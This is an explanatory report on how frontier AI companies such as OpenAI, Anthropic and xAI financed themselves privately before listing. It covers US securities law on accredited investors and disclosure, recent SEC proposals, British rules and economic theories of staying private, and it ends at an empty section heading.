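# Prolonged private financing of frontier AI companies and its effects on gains, control and disclosure

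## How frontier AI companies raise money before they list

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the best known, funded most of their growth through private financing, by selling shares and notes to investors they chose, without a public offering. Anthropic (2026) announced a private round of $65 billion in May 2026. A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI is still private.

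Private financing on this scale raises four questions:

- Access: who could invest before the listing, and who could not?
- Timing: how much of the company's growth had already happened when the public first got the chance to buy?
- Control: who decides what the company does, once founders, suppliers and early investors have written their rights into its charter and contracts?
- Disclosure: how much did the public know about the company's finances and risks before it published a prospectus, the disclosure document for a public offering?

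A listing can let the public buy shares in a company without much changing who controls it. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares, for instance, but an entity that belongs to the company's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Shares, rounds and valuations

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. For example, a small company might have 75 shares, all held by its founders and staff. In a funding round, it creates 25 new shares and sells them to investors for $4 each, raising $100. The company's valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares, now 100, which gives $400. Investors call this the "post-money" valuation because it includes the $100 just raised. The "pre-money" valuation is $300. The investors paid $100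 for a quarter of the company, and nobody offered $400 for all of it. A private company's trillion-dollar valuation is calculated the same way.

An engineer who held 15 of the original 75 shares owned 20% of the company before the round and owns 15% after it. This drop in her percentage is called dilution, and it doesn't necessarily make her poorer. If her shares were worth $2 each a year ago and are worth $4 now, her stake has grown from $30 to $60 even though she owns a smaller percentage of the company.

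Companies label their larger funding rounds alphabetically, starting at Series A, and few reach the later letters. Anthropic's May 2026 round was a Series H, which Fortune (2026) described as rarely seen. In venture capital slang, according to the same article, a "unicorn" is a private company valued at $1 billion or more, and a "hectocorn" is one valued at about $100 billion. There was no settled term for a private company valued near $1 trillion.

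Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary (common) shares if someone buys the company or it closes down. If the small company above is sold for $150, the investors can take their $100 back first, leaving $50 for everyone else. If it is sold for $800, they do better by converting to common shares and taking their quarter of the price, $200.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares later, often at a discount to the price in a later round. If the next round's price is $5 a share, a lender who put in $80 with a 20% discount pays $4 a share and gets 20 shares. Notes let a company raise money now and settle its valuation later. They can also add to its reported losses when its value rises, because the shares it owes noteholders become more expensive. Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 arose this way. EconoTimes'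 *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) traces $72.4 billion of it to changes in the fair value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

In a tender offer, employees or early investors of a private company sell existing shares to chosen buyers. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. The company receives no money from the sale, but its staff can turn shares into cash without a listing, which removes one of the older reasons to go public.

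A strategic investor is also a supplier, customer or partner of the company it funds. Amazon is the clearest case. By the end of June 2026 it had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, $8 billion through convertible notes and $10 billion through non-voting preferred shares, according to EconoTimes' account of Amazon's quarterly filing. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service between May 2026 and April 2036, about six times what Amazon had invested. The arrangement is not a round trip, because the spending buys real computing, but it gives Amazon an interest in Anthropic's cloud spending as well as in the value of its shares.

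Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's for-profit business took the same legal form in October 2025. This form does not limit how much a company can raise or from whom.

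### Who put in the money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so its first backers were donors, who received no shares. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment, with a cap on returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. By 2023 Microsoft's commitments had reached about $13 billion. Large-scale venture capital followed in October 2024, when Thrive Capital led a $6.6 billion round. The Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as the largest investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, puts the company's valuation after that round at $852 billion. Microsoft's $13 billion and these three rounds add up to about $180 billion in commitments, some of which may arrive later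 or depend on conditions.

Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Wealthy individuals led its earliest rounds, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Amazon and Google joined as strategic investors from 2023. By February 2026, its lead investors were large institutions. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, and the investment firm Coatue led the $30 billion Series G.

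Anthropic's Series H in May drew nearly every type of large private investor. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led it. The other participants Anthropic lists include Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which manage ordinary people's savings; the state-backed funds Temasek and MGX; and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion raised.

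The total Anthropic raised before listing depends on what is counted. The Bleeding Edge's *How much has Anthropic actually raised?* (2026) adds up the rounds from Series A ($124 million) to Series G and gets $48.4 billion. Series H brings that to about $113 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, puts the total at $141 billion. The two totals are compatible, since the lettered rounds leave out separate deals such as Amazon's $8 billion of notes, and Google probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. The higher figure is the better measure of what Anthropic had received, but it leaves out money that investors had promised and not yet paid. At the end of June, Anthropic still had $15 billion available from Amazon alone under a financing facility.

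Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company raised at least $32 billion in three rounds: $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. The money came from venture firms, asset managers, Gulf state funds and the chipmaker Nvidia. xAI also borrowed money. In February 2026, without ever having listed its own shares, it merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion.

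### Why the rounds became so large

The money goes mainly on computing. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips running for months, and serving it to customers takes more. Companies have to reserve the chips, buildings and electricity well before the revenue arrives, and a company with a few hundred million dollars in sales cannot pay for data centres out of its earnings. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had sales of only $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

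Revenue has since jumped, but compute commitments have grown even more. By early November 2026, Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments and third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that quarter's pace, the commitments equal about 13 years of sales. The smaller figure of $417 billion in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) covers only future leases, and Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion predates the amended filing. Comparing the commitments with current sales somewhat overstates the burden, because Anthropic's revenue is multiplying each year and the payments fall due over a long period. But spending $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a $567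 million loss.

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. This complicates the idea that computing costs drove the fundraising, since one would expect those costs to have used up the money. At least $65 billion had arrived only that spring, which explains part of the balance. The rest is probably there to cover future bills. A supplier that builds data centres for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay in 2030, and a large balance gives some assurance of that.

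Some suppliers have gone further and financed the bills themselves. Under a March 2026 agreement, the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic normally owes 9% a year and adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. Such arrangements finance the company as a funding round does, but a count of funding rounds would omit them.

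### From private to public

A company that wants to list in the United States files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The main part of the statement is the prospectus. The company may first submit a draft confidentially. Anthropic did so on 1 June 2026 and announced only that it had submitted the draft, giving no financial figures (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the public version almost five months later, on 26 October, which gave investors 24 days to read it before trading began.

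Anthropic's offering grew in its last days. On 17 November, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day, Anthropic and its banks agreed on 980 million shares at $83, which raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compared this record with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) reported final proceeds of about $93.5 billion. Nearly all of the money went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold.

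Alongside the public offering, Anthropic privately sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares, at the same $83 each, to seven companies that make chips or run data centres: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Including this sale, Anthropic itself took in about $117.6 billion in one week, nearly as much as it had raised in the previous five years.

*SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes SpaceX's listing as the first of three very large AI listings that investors expected during the year. SpaceX raised nearly $86 billion, including the banks' extra shares, at an initial valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026).

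OpenAI was to be the third. It also submitted a confidential draft, in June according to Dina, though Primack places it a few weeks before Anthropic's. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, and that the March round gave it flexibility on timing. Meanwhile, it went back to private investors, who offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion in September while OpenAI held out for $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*.

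The investors' figure has so far proved closer. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was seeking about $20 billion, down from $30 billion or more, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which relays that report, adds that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the round. A week later, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) put the amount secured at $11 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December the round was still open, investor interest had fallen short of the company's hopes, and OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

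### What "prolonged" means

Whether these companies stayed private for a long time depends on the measure. Three are common: the years from founding to listing, the money raised before listing, and the value reached by then.

| Company | Years from founding to listing | Raised privately | Valuation before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost 11, not yet listed | About $180 billion, including commitments | $852 billion (March 2026); seeking $1.25 trillion |
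| Anthropic | Between 5 and 6 | About $141 billion | $965 billion (May 2026) |
| xAI | About 3, as part of SpaceX | At least $32 billion | $250 billion (at the February 2026 merger) |

Google listed in 2004, six years after its founding, at about the same age as Anthropic. But Anthropic grew much more while private, which a count of years does not measure. Google was valued at about $23 billion at its offering price and had raised only tens of millions of dollars from venture investors. Anthropic's last private valuation was about 40 times Google's valuation at its offering. OpenAI is the only one of the three whose private period is also long in years, and even that count overstates it, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell for its first three years or so.

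Each measure suits a different question. The value a company had reached when it listed matters most for timing, because it marks the point at which the public could first share in any further gains. The amount it raised is more useful for studying control, because investors can ask for rights each time a company needs their money. The number of years it stayed private matters for disclosure, because the company published no prospectus in that time.

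xAI fits none of the measures well. It reached the stock market at three years old inside a company that was 24, and a member of the public who wants to own part of it has to buy rockets and satellites too.

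## What the law says about who may invest and what must be disclosed

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares in the United States must either register the sale with the SEC, which means publishing a prospectus, or qualify for an exemption. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised their private money through the Act's exemptions. The most important exemption has no limit on the amount raised, so it can cover a round as large as Anthropic's $65 billion one. It restricts who may buy the shares and how the company may find buyers.

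### How a private offering works

Section 4(a)(2) of the Act exempts sales that don't involve a "public offering", a term the Act leaves undefined. The Supreme Court set a test in a 1953 case about Ralston Purina, an animal-feed company that had sold unregistered shares to hundreds of its employees. The Court held that the exemption covers sales to buyers who can "fend for themselves" and have access to the kind of information a registration statement would contain. Ralston Purina's buyers, who included a stenographer and a loading foreman, did not meet that test.

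It is hard to predict whether a court will think a buyer can fend for herself. In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which sets more definite conditions. A company that meets them can be confident that its offering counts as private. Most private placements use Rule 506 of that regulation, according to an SEC bulletin for investors.

Under Rule 506(b), a company may not advertise the investment, but it can raise an unlimited amount from any number of accredited investors and up to 35 other people, according to the SEC's *Private Placements* page. Those 35 must understand finance well enough to judge the investment, alone or with an adviser. If even one of them invests, the company must provide specified disclosures, including an audited balance sheet, according to LawCast's *A Drill Down On Rule 506 Of Regulation D* (2019). A company with large institutions waiting to invest therefore has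 little reason to admit non-accredited investors.

Rule 506(c) lets a company advertise an offering anywhere, but every buyer must be an accredited investor and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this, according to the SEC's *General solicitation* (2024). The SEC adopted the rule in 2013, after Congress told it in 2012 to lift the old ban on advertising, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Companies used to verify a buyer's status by collecting tax returns, bank statements or a letter from an accountant. In March 2025 SEC staff accepted a simpler method, in which the company sets a high minimum investment, such as $200,000 for an individual, and gets written confirmation that the buyer qualifies and has not borrowed the money to make the investment.

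Buyers under either rule receive restricted securities, which they generally cannot resell without registration or another exemption (Securities Lawyer 101, 2026). If the company doesn't report publicly, they usually have to wait a year before reselling. The company's contracts often also require its approval for any transfer.

Two other exemptions admit ordinary investors but limit how much a company can raise. The limit is $5 million a year through crowdfunding and $75 million a year under Regulation A, a lighter form of public offering. Anthropic's May 2026 round was more than 800 times the larger limit. Frontier AI companies could have registered an offering at any time, so the law never required them to exclude small investors. But they had no practical way to include many small investors directly while staying private.

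### Who counts as an accredited investor

An individual can qualify in any of these ways:

- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, not counting the main home;
- an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, and a reasonable expectation of the same this year;
- one of three securities-industry licences (Series 7, 65 or 82), regardless of wealth.

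Directors and executive officers of the company selling the shares also qualify. Most companies, trusts and other entities need more than $5 million in assets or investments, according to the SEC's *Accredited Investors* page.

Under the US wealth and income tests for accredited investors, a retired dentist with $1.1 million in savings qualifies, but a machine-learning researcher who earns $190,000 and has saved $300,000 does not, even if she understands the company's technology well enough to explain it to its investors.

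The SEC set the dollar thresholds for accredited investors in 1982 and has never raised them, although US prices have more than tripled since. It tightened the test once, in 2011, by excluding the main home from net worth. *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, a paper by SEC economists (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025), cites an earlier staff estimate that 1.8% of households qualified in 1983 and 18.5% in 2022. The 2022 figure equals 24.3 million households, according to Cooley PubCo (2023). InvestmentNews reported that SEC staff expected about 30% to qualify by 2032.

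PK (2026), in *How Many Accredited Investors Are There in America?*, calculates from the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey that 17.5% of households, or 23.6 million, qualify. This is slightly lower than the SEC staff's estimate because PK splits household income between spouses for the individual test, while SEC staff counted all of it, which gives an upper bound. By PK's method, the share has grown quickly, from 14.8% in the 2022 survey. Carman and colleagues surveyed people instead of households and found that 12.6% qualified in January 2024. About one household in six, or one adult in eight, therefore qualifies.

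PK also estimates that these households hold about 82% of private wealth in the United States. The more than four-fifths of households that the accredited-investor rule excludes therefore hold less than a fifth of the wealth, which helps explain how companies could raise such large sums without them.

### The case for the limits and the case against

The argument for limiting who may invest starts from the lack of information. A company making a private placement need not provide the disclosure that a registered offering requires, and the SEC's bulletin warns that buyers may be unable to tell whether the price is fair. They may also be unable to sell. Wealth serves as a rough substitute for the missing safeguards because a wealthy person can survive a total loss and pay for advice. In 2020 Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, called the definition of an accredited investor "the single most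 important investor protection in the private market" and objected to amendments that added new ways to qualify without indexing the old thresholds to inflation.

Opponents argue that the rule is unfair because it lets wealthier people buy investments that others cannot, whatever either group knows. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, criticised the test in a press release for its "binary approach" based only on income or net worth (SEC, 2019). The fairness objection is stronger when companies grow as large in private as Anthropic did, because households that have to wait for the listing miss more of the growth.

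A survey of 6,392 people by Carman and colleagues offers some evidence on whether wealth is a good substitute for knowledge. Accredited investors answered 5.9 of 11 questions about mutual funds correctly, against 3.7 for other investors. About a third of the accredited investors had no bachelor's degree, and 16.6% reported that someone had once persuaded them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return, compared with 10.1% of other investors. This last difference is weak evidence of gullibility, because some people may have had safe bank products in mind and richer people probably hear more sales pitches. The mutual fund scores are still a reason to doubt that accredited investors as a group are equipped to value OpenAI.

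Wealth is a better guide to whether someone can bear a loss, but the wealth test is also loose. Excluding retirement accounts lowers the share of people who qualify from 12.6% to 9.4%. So about a quarter of accredited investors qualify only because of their retirement savings, and a large loss could hurt them badly.

The SEC is considering letting people qualify by passing an examination, which would answer the objection that the rule ignores knowledge. But it would not help someone who passes and then loses her savings. Limiting each person's investment to a share of income or wealth would address that risk more directly, and US crowdfunding rules already do this for people who are not accredited.

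### When a private company must start reporting

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 can force a company to report publicly even if it has never made a public offering. Congress added the section in 1964 because thousands of people could own shares in a company that disclosed almost nothing to them. A company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of shares if, at the end of its financial year, that class has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. The company has 120 days to file, and must then publish regular reports much as a listed company does. It doesn't have to list its shares, but it has less reason to stay unlisted once it bears the cost of reporting.

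Nearly everything depends on who counts as a holder of record, which broadly means a name on the company's own register. Suppose a company's common shares have the following owners:

| Owners | People or institutions | Holders counted |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions investing directly | 400 | 400 |
| Accredited individuals | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Other individuals | 300 | 300 |
| Ten pooled vehicles with 90 investors each | 900 | 10 |
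| Employees paid in shares | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,800 | 1,910 |

The company has 7,800 owners in the ordinary sense but is still below the limit. The pooled vehicles are usually special purpose vehicles, which collect investors' money and hold the shares of one company. Each vehicle counts as one owner, as does a mutual fund with a million savers. The employees are not counted because the law excludes people who received their shares as pay in exempt transactions.

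However, a company must count the investors behind a vehicle if it knows, or has reason to know, that people are using the vehicle mainly to get around the count. That purpose is hard to prove because a vehicle usually has other uses, such as sparing the company the work of dealing with 90 small shareholders.

An investment vehicle normally avoids regulation as an investment company by either having no more than 100 investors or admitting only "qualified purchasers", a richer group than accredited investors. An individual needs at least $5 million of investments to qualify.

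The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 created the qualified-purchaser route, which let private funds take money from many more investors. It also stopped states from requiring registration of Rule 506 offerings. Before that, a company raising money across the country had to satisfy each state's rules or find an exemption in each one. The act clearly made it easier to raise money privately, and economists have studied how far it encouraged companies to stay private.

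The next large change came with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, signed in April 2012. Until then, a company had to begin reporting once it had 500 holders of any kind, including employees who owned shares outright. Facebook told prospective investors in January 2011 that it expected to pass 500 holders that year and to begin public reporting by April 2012, and it listed in May 2012. The Act raised the limit to 2,000 and excluded employees' shares. These changes removed one of the main pressures on companies to go public, although Congress presented the law as help for companies that wanted to do so.

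For companies that pay thousands of staff in shares, excluding employees from the holder count probably matters more than the higher limit. It also gives them a reason to supervise resales closely, because an outsider who buys an employee's shares does count. A tender offer with a few large buyers, like OpenAI's in October 2025, lets staff sell without adding many names to the register.

### What private and listed companies disclose

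A company that uses Rule 506 files Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the company's name and address, its directors and executives, the exemption it is using, the amount offered and sold, and the number of investors so far. It contains no accounts, and the company can decline to give its revenue range. A company that relies directly on section 4(a)(2) files no Form D, but LawCast notes that it then loses the protection from state registration rules.

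Employees may receive more information. Rule 701 lets a private company pay staff in unregistered shares, up to a yearly limit that for a large company is usually 15% of the outstanding shares of that class. If the awards exceed $10 million in 12 months, the company must give those employees its financial statements and a summary of the risks before they acquire the shares. The statements can be unaudited if no audited ones exist, and the company can require employees to keep them confidential. The SEC has enforced this duty, finding in 2005 that Google had issued more than $80 million of stock options before its listing without registering them or giving employees the required financial information.

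| | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| New share sales | Form D, or no filing | Registration statement with a prospectus |
| Accounts | No public filing; some employees receive statements | Audited annual accounts and unaudited quarterly ones |
| Risks | Some employees receive a summary | Risk factors in the prospectus and annual report |
| Executive pay | No public filing | Yearly figures for the top executives |
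| Related-party deals | No public filing | Deals above $120,000 with directors, executives or large shareholders |
| Major events | No public filing | A report on Form 8-K, usually within four business days |

A related-party deal is one between the company and someone with influence over it, such as a contract with a director's other business. Form 8-K covers events such as a large acquisition, a chief executive's departure or the signing of a major contract outside the normal course of business. Companies also file their most important contracts as exhibits.

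Large private investors get far more information than Form D contains. They negotiate for accounts, forecasts and sometimes a board seat or observer, so the difference in the table is mainly between what the company tells the public and what it tells investors with enough money to bargain. The public also learns some information indirectly, because a listed company must describe its own material investments. This is why Amazon's quarterly filing includes details of its financing of Anthropic.

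Fraud law prohibits private companies from lying to investors, just as it does listed ones. But people who buy registered shares can sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving intent to deceive, a remedy that private buyers don't have. A company selling shares privately can also often lawfully stay silent about a problem, as long as the omission doesn't make its other statements misleading.

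### Confidential drafts and the time the public gets to read

Companies that go public move abruptly from private to public disclosure, and the SEC lets them delay that move until late in the process. SEC staff comment on a confidential draft of the registration statement and the company revises it, sometimes over several rounds, before the public sees it. The JOBS Act let companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue file confidentially. SEC staff opened this option to all companies in 2017 and extended it further in March 2025, so Anthropic could use it even though its sales were far above the original limit.

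The company must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of meetings where managers and banks present the shares to investors. The JOBS Act originally required 21 days, but Congress shortened the period in 2015. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so its roadshow could begin on 10 November at the earliest. Trading began 24 days after the filing, which left investors little time to study a company that had grown privately for five years.

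Since 2019 the SEC has let any company hold "testing the waters" meetings with large institutional investors before it files publicly. These investors may hear about the business and its plans months before small investors can read the prospectus.

The SEC publishes its staff's comments from the confidential review, along with the company's replies, no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. The letters on Anthropic's filing could appear from mid-December 2026, and they should show which of the company's first explanations the staff thought inadequate. By then, investors who bought in the offering will have owned their shares for about a month.

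### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the reforms that attracted attention are still proposals. The changes that took effect came mainly from SEC staff, who can revise their own guidance without a vote of Congress. In March 2025 they introduced the new verification method and widened confidential review. In August 2025 they dropped an informal limit on closed-end funds, which don't have to repay investors on demand. The staff had long required any closed-end fund with more than 15% of its assets in private funds to sell its shares only to accredited investors. Small investors can now buy closed-end funds that put much more into private funds. Ordinary mutual funds, which do repay on demand, still face a 15% limit on illiquid assets.

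Also in August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Labor Department and the SEC to make it easier to invest in private assets through 401(k) accounts, the most common workplace retirement plans in the United States. Federal law had not banned private assets from these plans, but employers mostly avoided them for fear that workers would sue over high fees or poor results. An order alone does little to remove that fear.

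The House passed the INVEST Act in December 2025. The bill would let people qualify as accredited investors through an examination or relevant expertise, and it would adjust the wealth and income thresholds for inflation every five years, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*. The new routes would widen the pool of accredited investors, while the inflation adjustments would slow its growth. The bill would also let small venture capital funds take 500 investors instead of 250. The Senate had not approved it by the spring of 2026. In July a member of the House introduced another bill, which would let people qualify by taking professional advice, according to Almazora's *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients* (2026). Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by early January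 2027, when the new Congress begins.

The SEC has meanwhile acted on its own. On 30 September 2026 it asked for comments on accepting an examination, to be written by the brokerage industry's regulator FINRA, and qualifications such as a public accountant's licence or a Chartered Financial Analyst charter (SEC, 2026). According to Hunter's *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (2026), anyone aged 18 or over could take the test, which would have about 75 questions and cost about $100, and a pass would last ten years. A request for comments comes before any final rule, and the 1982 thresholds were still in force when Hunter wrote in October.

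The same package included proposed rules for funds. They would let advisers charge performance fees, which are a share of the gains, to more types of fund. They would also let interval funds, which buy back some of their shares at set times, schedule those purchases more flexibly. The SEC expects these changes to bring more private investments into funds that the public can buy. Performance fees carry a risk when a fund holds assets that rarely trade, such as stakes in private AI companies. These assets have no daily market price, so the fund has to estimate their value. Hunter points out that new investors may overpay if the estimate is too high, while an adviser's fee may depend on the same estimate.

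Other proposals would reduce what listed companies disclose. Public companies have had to report quarterly since 1970, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting*. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them replace their three quarterly filings with one half-yearly report. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) notes that companies could still publish earnings as often as they like, and presents the plan as part of a wider effort to make going and staying public more attractive.

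Lower compliance costs could persuade some companies to list sooner, but these costs are an unlikely reason for a company that can raise $65 billion privately to delay. Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) reports that three bodies representing advisers and analysts oppose the plan, warning of wider information gaps and higher costs. A group of Wharton professors argues that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Investors could miss a reversal like Anthropic's swing from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. A listed company on a half-yearly schedule could leave such a change out of its regular filings until its annual report the following year.

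A separate proposal of 19 May would extend lighter disclosure rules, now reserved for smaller and newer companies, to an estimated 81% of reporting companies. It would also give every newly public company, whatever its size, five years before it could enter the category with the strictest duties, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal in time, OpenAI could list at a valuation above $1 trillion and spend its first years under rules written for much smaller companies. The SEC also plans to cut disclosure of executive pay, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. In September it proposed to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals to a vote, according to Hunter's *The SEC's Five Deregulatory Moves in September* (2026).

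If all these proposals took effect, more people could buy shares in private companies and listed companies would have to tell their shareholders less, so the legal difference between private and listed companies would narrow.

### How British law differs

In the United Kingdom, every limited company, listed or not, must file annual accounts at Companies House, a register that anyone can search for free. A large company's accounts must be audited. Companies must also name anyone who controls more than 25% of their shares or votes. These filings contain much less information than a prospectus, and the accounts can appear nine months after the financial year ends. But a British company with Anthropic's revenue would have published audited figures every year while it was private.

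British law is also looser than American law about which individuals may invest, and its financial thresholds are considerably lower. Companies can promote unlisted shares to people who certify that they earn at least £100,000 a year or have net assets of at least £250,000, excluding their home and pension, and to people who certify that they are experienced investors. The British rules suggest that a country can require large private companies to publish accounts without forcing them to list, although most of the companies they cover are far smaller than OpenAI.

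### Who actually invested

The law allows accredited investors to buy private securities, but PK observes that they still have to find opportunities and "talk your way in", and the companies in greatest demand choose their buyers. In a survey by Carman and colleagues, only 4.3% of accredited investors reported owning any private securities, compared with 1.3% of the whole sample. More than half of the owners in the whole sample did not qualify as accredited. Some had probably bought lawfully under other rules or had qualified in the past, and others may have misunderstood the question.

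The SEC has limited information on the Regulation D market and no data on how many individuals meet the financial tests, Free Writings & Perspectives (2023) reports, so its staff estimate the number from household surveys. Form D also provides little information about a particular company's investors. When xAI raised $6 billion in December 2024, its form recorded 97 investors and a minimum investment of $77,593 but did not name any of the investors.

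## What economic theory predicts when companies stay private

US law allowed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to stay private but didn't require it. *Go Public or Stay Private* describes the choice as a simple trade-off. Private ownership gives managers more freedom to run the company as they like, but investors charge more for capital when they can't easily sell their shares. A company stays private as long as its managers value that freedom more than the extra cost. Tender offers lower that cost, so they should keep companies private longer.

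### Secrets and the cost of informing investors

Investors pay more for a company's shares if they know what makes it valuable, but competitors can use the same information. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, modelled a company that can prove its quality only by disclosing information that also helps its competitors. Each disclosure raises the share price but makes the company's knowledge less valuable, so the company has a reason to reveal only part of what it knows.

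Suppose a new training method makes a company worth $20 billion, including $2 billion it is about to raise. Investors who don't know about the method would value the company at $12 billion. If competitors learn about the method, they will copy it, and the company will be worth $17 billion.

| What the company does | True value | Fraction sold for $2 billion | Value the existing owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
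| Tells nobody | $20 billion | 16.7% | $16.7 billion |
| Tells everyone | $17 billion | 11.8% | $15 billion |
| Tells a few investors in confidence | $20 billion | 10% | $18 billion |

A company's owners do best by sharing information with a few investors in confidence, which they can do in a private round but not in a public offering.

In *Organization capital, large startups, and the dearth of IPOs*, Fahlenbrach, Sanz and Stulz (2026) extend the argument from inventions to organisation capital, the methods and working relationships that make a company productive. They argue that startups relying heavily on organisation capital tend to stay private and grow large, and that plentiful private money alone cannot explain this pattern. An earlier version, *Why Do Startups Become Unicorns Instead of Going Public?*, adds that competitors can take this know-how more easily if a company lists before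 its position is secure.

The theory that companies stay private to protect their secrets only partly fits frontier AI companies. A prospectus doesn't have to explain how to train a model, so a listing reveals few technical secrets. But a listing does reveal revenue, costs and supplier contracts, which helps competitors set prices and helps suppliers negotiate. Confidential disclosure to investors is also less safe when an investor has stakes in several competitors, as Amazon has in OpenAI and Anthropic.

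In a 1999 model by Thomas Chemmanur and Paolo Fulghieri, a company's decision to list depends partly on how much it costs investors to evaluate it. A venture capital fund can evaluate the company once, while in a public offering many investors each have to do the same work, and they pay less for the shares to cover the cost. But a fund with much of its money in one company wants a higher return for the risk. The company should therefore list once outsiders can evaluate it cheaply, which usually happens as it becomes older and better known.

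By that reasoning, OpenAI should have listed already, because it is one of the best-known companies in the world. The prediction is weaker if private investors can also spread their risk. Anthropic's Series H included asset managers and state funds so large that even a billion dollars is a small part of their portfolios, so they have less reason to demand a premium.

What small investors miss when they can't join a private round depends on the return private investors expect to earn. If competition pushes that return down until it only just covers the risk, excluded savers miss a fairly priced gamble. But if private investors earn extra for holding a concentrated stake, savers miss a real premium, since they could have held a tiny stake instead. One very successful company isn't enough evidence to tell which case is true, because the failures have to be counted too.

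### Oversight and short-term pressure

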